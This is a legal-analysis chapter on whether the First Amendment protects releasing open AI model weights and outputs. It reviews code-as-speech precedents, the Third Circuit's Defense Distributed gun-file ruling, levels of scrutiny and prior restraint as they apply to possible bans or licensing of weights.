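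Another professor, Peter Junger, challenged the same regulations because he wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. The Ninth Circuit panel had relied on evidence of how cryptographers used code, but the Sixth Circuit found it enough that code could express ideas. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the regulations were lawful. *Junger* still binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, though it concerned only source code.

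*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) went further, accepting that object code can be speech. Eric Corley had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, in both source and object code, and film studios sued him under a copyright statute that prohibited distributing such tools. The Second Circuit considered who receives the communication. It reasoned that commands to a computer are never speech, while a program's communication with its user may or may not be. Code that one programmer shares with another, whether source or object code, is speech if it conveys information a person can understand. Corley still lost, because the statute targeted the program's ability to unlock a disc, not the information it conveyed. The decision is binding in Connecticut, New York and Vermont.

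The Second Circuit had already held in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000) that one kind of software was not speech. The program told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and its sellers wanted customers to obey the signals without thinking about them. The court reasoned that the program was meant to produce action without engaging the recipient's mind or will. A chatbot that explains a tax form does engage the user's mind, but a model that operates a computer on its own may not engage anyone's.

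### The Third Circuit's decision on gun files

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general demanded that Defense Distributed, the company that had failed to get a preliminary injunction from the Fifth Circuit in 2016, stop publishing its gun files for the state's residents. That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute certain files, by any means, to a person in New Jersey who is not registered or licensed as a gun manufacturer. The statute covers computer-aided design files, and other code or instructions stored and displayed as a digital model, that someone may use to program a 3D printer to make a firearm or a component such as a receiver or magazine. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, whose members wanted the files, argued in court that the statute violated the First Amendment.

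On 12 February 2026 a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, affirmed the dismissal of their complaint. It agreed with the earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that judges cannot assume it does, because code also makes machines do things. The challenger must show that the use of code that the law restricts involves communicating ideas. The First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison with a musical score because a score, unlike code, cannot carry out a purely inexpressive task.

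The court listed five considerations for deciding whether code has coverage:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source or object code;
- how people use it in context;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom;
- the purpose for which it operates;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

The plaintiffs also argued that their files were speech because they contained information. They relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions. The Court remarked in that case that creating and disseminating information is speech, but the Third Circuit regarded the remark as unnecessary to the decision. It said the Supreme Court had assumed that the data might be a mere commodity and had struck down the law because it suppressed marketing messages the state disliked. The plaintiffs'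 other main authority was *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), about an illegally recorded phone call between union negotiators. The Third Circuit said the Supreme Court had protected disclosure of the recording because the purpose of disclosing it, like that of handing out a pamphlet, was to tell people what the negotiators had said.

The court compared code to navigational charts, citing *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). In that case, the Ninth Circuit treated a book about mushrooms as thought and expression, but an aeronautical chart as a technical tool that pilots follow, like a compass.

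This comparison helps the government, because a weights file is at least as technical as a chart. But the chart cases that *Winter* discussed were about whether publishers were liable for accidents caused by errors in their charts. A challenger to a weights ban could accept that liability and still object to the ban, which is more like forbidding anyone to publish even accurate charts.

The Third Circuit found that the complaint lacked the facts needed to apply the court's five considerations, so it did not decide whether gun files are speech or whether New Jersey's law is constitutional. The plaintiffs had listed many file types without explaining which ones could program a printer. Some of their examples, such as text files about federal gun laws, were plainly outside the statute. They alleged that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", which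 the court treated as a bare conclusion. The trial judge had invited them to add details, but they declined. The panel also rejected a claim that the statute was too vague.

The Third Circuit refused on 10 April to rehear the case. Knapp (2026), in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, called the February decision a significant victory for the state. The restrictions do remain in force, but a plaintiff with a better complaint could still challenge them. Richmond Journal of Law & Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes the decision as both a new test and a new obstacle. The plaintiff in *CTRLPew v. Chiu* has already failed to overcome that obstacle. On 27 February, two weeks after the Third Circuit's ruling, a federal trial judge in Florida called its approach persuasive and refused temporary relief because the plaintiff had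 not supplied enough facts about its code.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation asked the Supreme Court on 10 August 2026 to hear the case, No. 26-184. Their lawyers' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) raises two questions. The first is whether the New Jersey court should have returned the case to Texas after the Fifth Circuit held that it belonged there. The second is whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code" as such, or only when the challenger shows further signs of expressiveness.

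Blackman and Flores argue that the Third Circuit considered function too early. Under *Junger*, a court first accepts that code is speech and then considers its practical effects when deciding how far the government may regulate it. They say the Supreme Court treats threats and incitement in the same order, even though both can cause serious harm. They also cite *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), in which the D.C. Circuit said that writing and sharing code is speech and that every appeals court to consider the question had agreed. But the government had conceded in *Green* that the First Amendment applied, so the court did not have to decide the question. The remark would still help a developer in a FRONTIER Act appeal, which would go to the D.C. Circuit.

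The appeals courts do disagree, but perhaps by less than the petition suggests. *Junger* was about source code that a professor wanted to post as an explanation. The Third Circuit dismissed a complaint that did not make clear what the files were. That court might well have found enough expression in Junger's website.

New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. According to the Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), the Court requested a response on 24 September, and the state filed its brief opposing review on 25 November. As of 2 December, the docket listed no further steps. The Court rarely takes a case without first requesting a response, so the request means that at least one justice was interested. However, the Court still turns down most petitions that reach this stage.

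If the justices take the case and rule for Defense Distributed, developers would start from a stronger position in challenging a weights ban. They might still fail to show that the First Amendment covers weights at all. The petition concerns code that communicates, and the main dispute over weights is whether they communicate anything.

### Applying the five considerations to a weights file

No court has applied the Third Circuit's considerations to weights. The results would depend partly on who released the model and why.

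The technical nature of model weights probably favours the government. Weights are neither source code nor object code, and they do nothing until a separate program loads them. A developer could therefore call them data, much as Defense Distributed called its design files "mere information stores". Government lawyers would answer that the weights determine what the machine does and that nobody can read them as a programmer reads Python. The developer would also need to distinguish the weights from the program code, documentation and licence that usually accompany them. People read those, but a ban on releasing weights would not restrict them, and the Third Circuit faulted Defense Distributed for mixing restricted files with unrestricted ones.

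The evidence about how people use model weights would be mixed. Most people who download a model run it without looking at the numbers in the file. But some researchers download models to study them, to test why they fail or to check another laboratory's published result. Similar evidence about cryptographers persuaded the panel in *Bernstein*. A developer should therefore give specific examples, such as named projects that needed the weights and could not have relied on access through a company's website.

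Whether a release counts as speech depends partly on who releases the weights and who receives them. A university laboratory that posts a model alongside a paper is addressing other researchers, which resembles the communication between programmers in *Corley*. It is less clear that a company communicates anything to a bank by supplying weights to its customer-service department. Public posting reaches both kinds of recipient. The government would also argue that the immediate recipient of the weights is always a computer.

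The purpose of a language model is harder to classify than that of a gun file or a DVD program. A printer uses a gun file to make a gun, while a language model generates text, which the First Amendment ordinarily covers. None of the four code cases involved software like this. A judge could treat text generation as another mechanical task, or as an expressive purpose that brings the weights within the First Amendment. This second view would be much harder to support for a model that designs proteins.

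A developer would have the most difficulty showing what the weights communicate. Weights contain much information about the model's training data and behaviour, but the Third Circuit held that information alone is not enough. The developer would have to identify an idea that publishing the weights conveys to someone. For a research model, that idea could plausibly be "This training method works, and here is the result for you to check." This is less convincing for a commercial product released without an account of its training.

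A complaint alleging only that weights are information would probably fail in the Third Circuit. A university laboratory that described its research audience in detail would have a reasonable chance of surviving a motion to dismiss, because the judge must accept well-pleaded facts as true at that stage, though the laboratory would later have to prove them.

### The case against coverage

Critics of treating weights as speech start from how people use them. Rozenshtein argues that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, while weights serve mainly as instructions to a machine. In his example of a toy model, anyone who knows basic Python can follow the source code, but even an expert learns nothing by looking at a printout of the weights. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Securing the Weights* and classify the distribution of weights as conduct.

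On this view, a model does not count as speech merely because people can learn something from it. Rozenshtein quotes the law professor Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, and that robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach bank robbery. If teaching people about a thing made it speech, the First Amendment would cover everything. The Third Circuit adopted Kerr's bank example when it rejected *Junger*'s reasoning.

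In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) also argue that model weights fail the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct. The test considers whether someone intends to convey a particular message and whether the audience is likely to understand it. They argue that weights fail because training produces them, so no human writes them, and no human can read them. In their view, the model's outputs do not make the developer a speaker either. A video game designer wants players to experience a particular story, but developers build chatbots to answer questions the developers never thought about, often with information they do not have and opinions they do not share.

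Salib and colleagues accept that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. They regard general models as tools that people use for expression, among other things, and think such tools deserve some protection, but less than speech itself. Rozenshtein concedes that releasing weights as a protest against AI regulation would be symbolic speech. The government could still restrict it for a sufficiently important reason unrelated to the message.

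The weakest step in this argument is the inference that mainly functional code is not covered. Rozenshtein thinks code is speech only when its expressive function outweighs its functional one, but none of the four appeals courts adopted that test. The courts in *Junger* and *Corley* both found that code that did something useful was covered, and even the Third Circuit excluded only purely functional code. Some downloaders plainly use weights for scientific communication, even if they are a minority, so the government could not win just by showing that most people run the model. It would have to persuade a judge that the scientific use does not count, perhaps with Kerr's padlock argument.

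Rozenshtein also writes that courts have avoided treating object code as protected expression. In *Corley*, however, the Second Circuit treated object code as speech between programmers, reasoning that they could understand it with effort. That reasoning extends to weights only if experts can understand them too.

The argument that weights are not speech because people cannot read them would also exclude piano rolls. Few people can read the holes that control which notes a player piano sounds, yet a law banning rolls of a protest song would plainly restrict speech. Critics of treating weights as speech can reply that a composer wrote the song before anyone punched the holes, whereas a language model's weights contain no particular work to play. This is a good answer, but it shifts the argument from whether people can read the file to whether anyone is speaking through the machine's output.

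### The case for coverage

Open-model advocates made their first prominent First Amendment argument in March 2024, when the Commerce Department was collecting views on open weights. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a joint letter from civil-society groups and academics. Rozenshtein reports that it cited the source-code cases and warned that export controls on publishing weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". The letter said only that courts "may find" that the First Amendment applies. The Center's own submission two days later, CDT (2024), likewise said only that the government may need to tailor its policies to satisfy the First Amendment.

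The scientific argument is strongest for models that researchers study. Scientists share data so that others can check their conclusions, and a model's weights can be both the result of one experiment and the material for the next. Rozenshtein answers that even if the First Amendment protects scientific data, people use weights mainly to run a model, not to describe the world. That is true of a popular chatbot but less true of a small model that a university trains to test a theory about learning, releasing the weights at several stages of training.

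A broader argument relies on a model's outputs. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, citing *Lamont* and many other cases. He also argues that AI companies speak through their products by choosing the training data, deciding how the model should behave and limiting what it will discuss. He compares these choices to a newspaper editor's. When Google's image generator produced historically absurd pictures in 2024, people blamed Google for the opinions they saw in them, and Google changed the product.

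Courts have only begun to consider whether AI outputs are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. The company argued that the chatbot's words were speech, but Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the suit on that ground. She doubted that a human had made an expressive choice about the outputs. She relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Barrett asked whether a person is still making an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful. *Garcia* settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Barthold objects that Jackson Pollock's painting was expressive even though he did not know exactly where the paint would land. Blackman and Flores quote a different part of Barrett's opinion, in which she accepted that an algorithm may simply carry out a human's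 expressive choice.

Mark and Scher favour restrictions on dangerous models and think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they agree with Barthold that it probably protects outputs. They reason that a person who uses a model to write an essay is speaking through it, even if its wording is not quite what the person had in mind. Salib and colleagues disagree about most outputs, so even scholars who agree about weights are divided on outputs.

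A ban on publishing weights need not affect a model's outputs, which is a problem for arguments that rely on them. A company could let the public use the same model on its own servers, with the same training data and editorial choices. Rozenshtein notes that most users already rely on models hosted this way. The listener's argument is much stronger against the Sanders-Casar bill, which would prohibit some systems altogether, than against a law that only stopped developers from posting the files.

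The argument from editorial choice is also harder to apply to open release. A developer may spend months training a model to avoid racist jokes or bomb recipes, but people who download it can remove those restrictions and add their own. The altered model's answers then reflect less of the developer's choices and more of the later user's. The developer could reply that publishing something for others to adapt is itself an expressive choice, as it might be with a play or a song. But every product involves design choices, and a court would want to know why choosing a model's training data differs from choosing engine parts.

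The best argument for coverage may be that weights are a tool for users' own expression. Rozenshtein accepts a version of it. He writes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though the game's object code is not itself protected, because the ban would stop people from playing. The Supreme Court has also considered the materials used to produce speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), it struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although blank paper has no message.

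The challenger would need to show that access to a hosted model is no substitute. A novelist might run an open-weight model because commercial services refuse to write violent scenes, and a journalist might use one to analyse leaked documents without sending them to a company. Hugging Face turned to an open model after its July 2026 break-in partly for a similar reason, though it was investigating an attack and not writing for the public. These examples address Rozenshtein's point that users can run models in the cloud, but the challenger would still face the problem that many uses of models have nothing to do with expression. The tax in *Minneapolis Star* fell on newspapers in particular, whereas a general weights ban would also apply to models that control machinery or screen loan applications.

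A judge might hold that the First Amendment does not cover releases of model weights, that it covers only those with a demonstrated research audience, or that a ban is a limited burden on users' speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends building First Amendment safeguards into any licensing scheme.

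### Whether anyone can now read weights

Salib and colleagues supported their claim that model weights are unreadable by citing the state of research in June 2024, when leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computation even to begin interpreting a medium-sized model. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, has advanced since then. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced some of the steps between a question and an answer in a Claude model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated an internal representation of Texas and then produced "Austin". When it wrote rhyming verse, it often selected the rhyme before writing the line. The researchers found satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

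In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model, are easier to understand than most researchers had believed. He estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. A government lawyer can no longer safely tell a court that nobody can understand anything in a weights file.

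These results help a challenger by weakening the claim that weights are unreadable, but they do not address the objection that nobody wrote them. Researchers run the model, measure its activity and use further software to interpret the measurements, whereas a programmer can read source code directly. People can also learn from things that are not speech, as a biologist does by looking at a cell. The representation of Texas arose in training, and no engineer put it there to tell other engineers something. The case for speech would be far stronger for a tiny model whose weights a researcher had worked out by hand to illustrate a theorem.

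Interpretability research matters more as evidence of how people use weights. Cammarata's estimate concerned an open model, and outsiders need a model's weights, not just its answers, to repeat this kind of work. A developer could cite such research to show that some recipients want weights to investigate scientific questions and publish their findings. The government could still make Kerr's padlock argument, since people can also take a lock apart and write about it. But the case for treating publishing weights as part of a scientific exchange is stronger in 2026 than it was when Salib and colleagues wrote.

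### Research papers and source code

An open release often includes a paper, training code and the program that runs the model, and the law on these is much more settled than the law on weights. A scientific paper is ordinary speech, so the government's critics in *Bernstein* needed no new theory to object to the licensing of Bernstein's article. Mark and Scher think that a scheme to classify AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional, but that commercial research might receive less protection than academic work.

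*Junger*, *Corley* and the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion support First Amendment protection for source code. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably also protects the algorithms that developers use to train and run models, because people write them, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. In the Third Circuit, a developer would still have to plead expressive use. That should be easy for training code published with a paper, and harder for thousands of lines of routine software that people read only to make a product work.

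These differences give legislators a reason to confine a ban to weights. A statute that also prohibited publishing the training method would be easier to challenge, because it would restrict material with a much better claim to count as speech. But a narrow ban would let a developer publish everything another laboratory needed to train a similar model, apart from the computing power and perhaps the data. Few could afford to do so for a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but for a small specialised model, a detailed paper and the code might be nearly as useful as the weights.

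## How strict the test would be for a ban or a licensing rule

Even if a court accepts that releasing weights is at least partly speech, the government can still win, and its chances depend largely on how legislators drafted the law. The Supreme Court usually applies strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content, and intermediate scrutiny to one that restricts it for another reason, such as its time or place. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the Court has been less consistent about laws that mainly regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally, sometimes applying intermediate scrutiny and sometimes a test close to rational basis review. Licensing rules are harder to defend because courts presume that requiring permission before speaking is invalid.

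### Bans based on what weights do

Government lawyers would probably begin with *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War, and a jury convicted him under a federal law against destroying the cards. The Supreme Court assumed that the burning was expressive but upheld the conviction. When an act combines speech and conduct, it held, the government may restrict the act if:

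- the Constitution gives the government power over the matter;
- the law furthers an important or substantial interest;
- that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression;
- the law restricts expression no more than the interest requires.

The Court thought draft cards helped the government run the draft, so destroying one caused the same problem whatever message the owner intended. Under later decisions, the fourth condition does not require the least restrictive means, so it is less strict than its wording suggests. The *O'Brien* test is now in effect a form of intermediate scrutiny.

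Whether the test applies usually depends on the third condition. A law is content-neutral if it applies regardless of what anyone says and the government's reason for it is unrelated to the message. The Supreme Court's standard example is a ban on outdoor fires, which a city can enforce against someone burning a flag. A ban on releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations looks similar, because an official could apply it without reading the model's output, and it would cover a protein-design model as well as a chatbot.

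Salib and colleagues think a law against releasing hazardous models would also pass, since it would restrict the transmission of weights "because of what they do", which is to enable dangerous capabilities. They add that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code. Their view has good support in *Corley*, where the Second Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny, and in *Junger*, where the Sixth Circuit said the same test would apply to the encryption rules.

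An older trial-court case is even closer to a weights ban. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), the government let Philip Karn export a book containing encryption source code but required a licence for a disk with the same code on it. The judge assumed that the disk was speech and upheld the requirement under *O'Brien*. He reasoned that officials were worried about foreigners using the disk to encrypt messages, not about the ideas in the code. A statute that let a laboratory publish its paper but not its weights would make much the same distinction. But an appeals court sent *Karn* back to the trial court after the regulations changed, so the ruling has little authority.

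The government might hope for an even weaker test. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. It held that the First Amendment did not apply, since the conduct that led to the closure had no expressive element. That holding would be hard to extend to a weights ban, which prohibits the publication itself. Salib, writing alone about AI outputs, proposes an intermediate test, the First Amendment review that applies to rules on loudspeakers.

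Paradis argued the opposite in a 2024 Lawfare article, saying that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a strong claim to count as "pure speech", which strict scrutiny protects. Even if that is right, strict scrutiny may not apply. A concert is also pure speech, but in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to New York City's control of concert volume in Central Park. A developer who wants strict scrutiny must show that legislators chose which models to ban because of what the models express.

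### Bans based on the information a model provides

A capability-based ban gives the developer a better chance of showing this. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned a federal law against giving "material support" to foreign terrorist organisations. The plaintiffs wanted to teach members of a Kurdish militant group how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The government argued that the statute regulated conduct, as it does when someone sends money or guns. The Supreme Court disagreed because these plaintiffs would break the law only by communicating. They could share general knowledge with the group but could not teach it a specific skill or give it expert advice, so the legality of their speech depended on what they said.

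Suppose Congress banned the release of any model that could give real help in making a biological weapon. Officials would test a model by asking it questions and having biologists judge the answers. A model that explained how to grow a dangerous pathogen would fail. A developer could argue that whether the ban applies depends on the information people would receive, as it did in *Humanitarian Law Project*.

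The government has two replies. The first is that a law is not always content-based just because officials must look at content to apply it. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court applied that principle to billboard rules that depended on whether a sign advertised something at the same location. But Austin's rules did not otherwise depend on what a sign said, whereas a weapons test exists to evaluate the substance of a model's answers. The second, stronger reply is that the plaintiffs in *Humanitarian Law Project* wanted to do the teaching themselves, while a developer who posts weights only supplies a model that may give information about pathogens when somebody asks.

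This second reply is even stronger for hacking. A model that breaks into a computer network causes harm without anyone reading or understanding its output, so a ban on releasing such models resembles the DVD case more than the terrorism case. Courts could therefore apply different tests to different clauses of the same statute. For example, the Sanders-Casar bill's "precursor characteristics" include help in designing weapons and a system's ability to modify its own functions, and the first is much more about information than the second.

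The FRONTIER Act's exception for information that is already public sensibly limits the power to stop a release to cases where the release would add to the danger. But a challenger could cite the exception as evidence that the power depends on information, because the Secretary of Commerce would have to compare what people could learn from the model with what they could read elsewhere.

*Humanitarian Law Project* also shows that the government can win a case even if the Court rejects its argument about which test applies. The Court upheld the statute by six votes to three, largely because of the national security interest, but it stressed that the law covered only support coordinated with a terrorist group and left people free to speak independently. A developer who posts weights publicly is not coordinating with anyone, so it could rely on the Court's reasoning about the test and argue that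 the outcome should be different in its case.

Barthold thinks most current proposals to regulate AI are content-based and would fail strict scrutiny. His examples are bans on AI companions for minors and on AI-provided expert advice, which restrict particular kinds of conversation. A compute threshold does not restrict any particular kind of conversation, so his conclusion does not apply to every weights ban.

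### Bans that single out speakers or viewpoints

Courts can also review a law more strictly if it treats some speakers worse than others. The Vermont statute in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) barred pharmacies from selling doctors' prescription records for use in marketing and barred drug companies from using the records to promote their products. Researchers could still get the records, as could state-backed educators who encouraged doctors to prescribe cheaper generic drugs. In its findings, the legislature objected that the companies' marketing conflicted with the state's goals. The Supreme Court held that the law disfavoured both a type of speech and a type of speaker, and applied heightened scrutiny.

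Exemptions in a weights ban could cause similar problems. Legislators might exempt universities, defence contractors, or companies that promise to keep their models politically neutral. The first two exemptions could have reasons unrelated to any message, such as the contractors' better security. The third would almost certainly make the law viewpoint-based, the kind of restriction courts tolerate least.

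A high compute threshold also singles out a few companies in practice, because only a handful can afford to cross it. In *Minneapolis Star*, the Supreme Court struck down a newspaper tax that exempted the first $100,000 of ink and paper each year. Only a few large papers had to pay, and the Court saw a danger that a state could use such a tax to punish its critics. But in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Court accepted special rules for cable operators because they controlled what reached their subscribers' televisions. Different treatment is permissible if it reflects a real difference between the speakers and not a preference for what some of them say. The amount of computation used in training could be such a difference if it is related to how dangerous a model is.

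How strictly a court would review a ban on Chinese models depends heavily on the stated reason for the ban. When the Supreme Court upheld the law against Chinese-controlled TikTok in 2025, it applied only intermediate scrutiny because Congress had a content-neutral concern about data collection. That concern is weaker for open weights, since people who run a model on their own computers need not send data to China. The risk of hidden security flaws in the files would be a more suitable reason. If members of Congress instead objected that the models repeat the Communist Party's position on Taiwan, an American who wanted to publish a modified version could argue that the law targeted a viewpoint.

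### What *Paxton* and *Chiles* changed

A statute that singles out speech by subject does not always face strict scrutiny. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a Texas law that requires commercial websites to check that visitors are adults if more than a third of the site's material is sexual content harmful to minors. The trial judge had applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, and the Fifth Circuit had applied rational basis review and allowed it. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that children have no right to see the material, so a state may use ordinary means such as age checks to keep it from them, and the resulting burden on adults is incidental.

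A government lawyer could describe compulsory testing before release in the same way. The lawyer would argue that criminals have no right to help with a biological weapon, and that a test is an ordinary means of keeping that help from them and burdens everyone else only incidentally. But *Paxton* depended on an old rule that some sexual material is protected for adults but not for children. The Court has never recognised a similar rule for technical information that is lawful for a scientist to read but dangerous for a terrorist to have.

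*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), an article named after the case and written by an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who represented the losing side, accepts that the decision lets courts apply different tests to burdens and bans, but argues that this applies only to laws about material harmful to minors. Even on a broader reading, *Paxton* would support a testing requirement more than a flat ban, because the majority distinguished its earlier internet cases on the ground that the laws in them had stopped adults from seeing the material altogether.

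*Paxton* also made strict scrutiny harder for the government to satisfy. The majority said that the test works only if nearly every law subjected to it fails, and it counted *Humanitarian Law Project* as the only case in which the Court had held that a law triggered strict scrutiny under the First Amendment and passed. Defenders of a capability-based ban could point out that the law upheld in that case was also a national security law.

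In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on 31 March 2026, the Court addressed laws that regulate conduct and speech together. Colorado prohibits licensed counsellors from practising "conversion therapy" on minors. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only conversation, objected that the law let her support a client through a gender transition but not help one who wanted to change an unwanted attraction. The lower courts treated the law as a regulation of medical treatment that affected speech incidentally, and applied rational basis review. Eight justices disagreed, holding that the law, as applied to Chiles, restricted speech because of its viewpoint and that the state could not avoid close review by calling her words a treatment.

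The Court also explained that a burden on speech is incidental if the law restricts speech only because the speech is integrally related to unlawful conduct, as with an offer to sell illegal drugs. A burden is also incidental if the law restricts expressive conduct only for reasons unrelated to its content, as a fire ordinance does when it bars someone from burning a flag. It does not matter whether the law mostly regulates conduct.

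This helps a university laboratory that brings an as-applied challenge. The government could not defeat the challenge by showing that most releases of weights are commercial and inexpressive, because the court would have to consider the law's effect on that laboratory. But the second kind of incidental burden still fits a compute threshold very well. The first kind would fit an offence like Britain's ban on image generators made for producing child sexual abuse material, because the maker intends a specific crime, but it fits a general-purpose model poorly because the developer has no particular crime in mind.

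*Chiles* would also make it difficult to argue that dangerous technical information falls outside the First Amendment. The Court repeated that only a few categories of speech, such as fraud and defamation, are unprotected, and that a state must show a long tradition of regulation to add another. Colorado cited the licensing of counsellors, but this did not persuade the Court because no state had attempted it before 1976. Secrecy rules for nuclear weapons data are a better example because they date back to 1946, but they cover only one technology.

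Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of rulings has left the federal government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. How narrow depends on the bill. A rule based on a compute threshold is most likely to get more lenient review, but compute is a poor measure of the danger. A rule based on a model's capabilities would fit the danger better but is more likely to face strict scrutiny.

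### The appeal over California's disclosure law

A case now before the Ninth Circuit about disclosing training data may affect this choice. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, including its general sources, approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law unconstitutionally compelled it to speak, was vague and took its trade secrets.

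On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the case. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that he could choose from three tests. Strict scrutiny is the usual test for laws that dictate what someone must say. An intermediate test, from *Central Hudson*, applies to commercial speech such as advertising. The most lenient, from *Zauderer*, applies to commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. Bernal classified the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models. He applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only for misleading advertising. He thought it too early to say whether California had demanded more than it needed, and he warned that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning.

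The company wants the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny, while California wants a more lenient test than Bernal's. In July 2026, Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had just filed a brief supporting the state, with almost 30 co-signatories. The court could decide only whether Bernal was right to refuse an injunction, or it could rule more broadly on which test applies to disclosure laws.

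Such a ruling would not determine whether weights are speech, because the summaries consist of ordinary words. It could clarify when a company's communications about its models count as commercial speech, which might matter to a developer that releases weights to promote a paid service. It might also make a ban slightly easier to justify. Under strict scrutiny, the government must explain why a milder measure would not work, and the obvious one is to make developers publish their safety test results. If the Ninth Circuit made disclosure laws very hard to defend, a government lawyer could argue that this alternative was not really available.

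xAI also argued that California's real motive was to root out certain kinds of bias, and cited a legislative analysis of the bill. Bernal found that the cited passage came from a supporter's testimony and that the statute did not mention bias. Courts may likewise reject a challenge to a weights ban that relies on hostile remarks from the hearings, unless the legislature put its hostility into its findings, as in *Sorrell*.

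### Why courts distrust prior restraints

A licensing rule also raises the question of whether the government may stop publication in advance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), a judge had shut down a Minneapolis scandal sheet under a state law against "malicious" newspapers, and its publisher risked punishment for contempt if he started it again. The Supreme Court struck down the law but remarked that the government could still stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Court refused by six votes to three to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed an injunction only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country or its people.

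There are practical reasons for treating advance restraints as worse than later punishment. An official whose job is to prevent harm will tend to refuse permission in doubtful cases, and the public cannot judge the refusal because it never sees the material. Also, people charged under a criminal statute can defend themselves by arguing that it is unconstitutional, but people punished for disobeying an injunction usually cannot argue that the injunction was.

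The main precedent for technical secrets is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a journalist without access to classified information, had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive* magazine planned to publish his article. The Atomic Energy Act let the government seek an injunction, and Judge Robert Warren granted one. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, and that wrongly ruling in the magazine's favour might lead to nuclear annihilation.

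The magazine appealed, but while the case was pending, a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that November. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so *Progressive* is only a trial judge's decision.

Warren's ruling would still help the government in a case about a single model, because he gave great weight to the risk of an irreversible catastrophe. A court may even find it easier to restrain a weights file than Morland's article, which was unquestionably speech. But Warren was ruling on a specific text, with sworn statements about what it revealed, so his decision offers little support for requiring every large developer to obtain permission. The way the case ended also shows that an injunction against one publisher achieves nothing once someone else releases something equivalent.

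A criminal ban might not be a prior restraint. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the government seized a man's businesses, including books and films that were not obscene, after he was convicted of selling obscene material. He argued that the seizure restrained his future speech. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying that a prior restraint is an order forbidding communications before they occur, and that he remained free to open another shop. Under that definition, a statute that made it a crime to publish certain weights would punish publication after it occurred.

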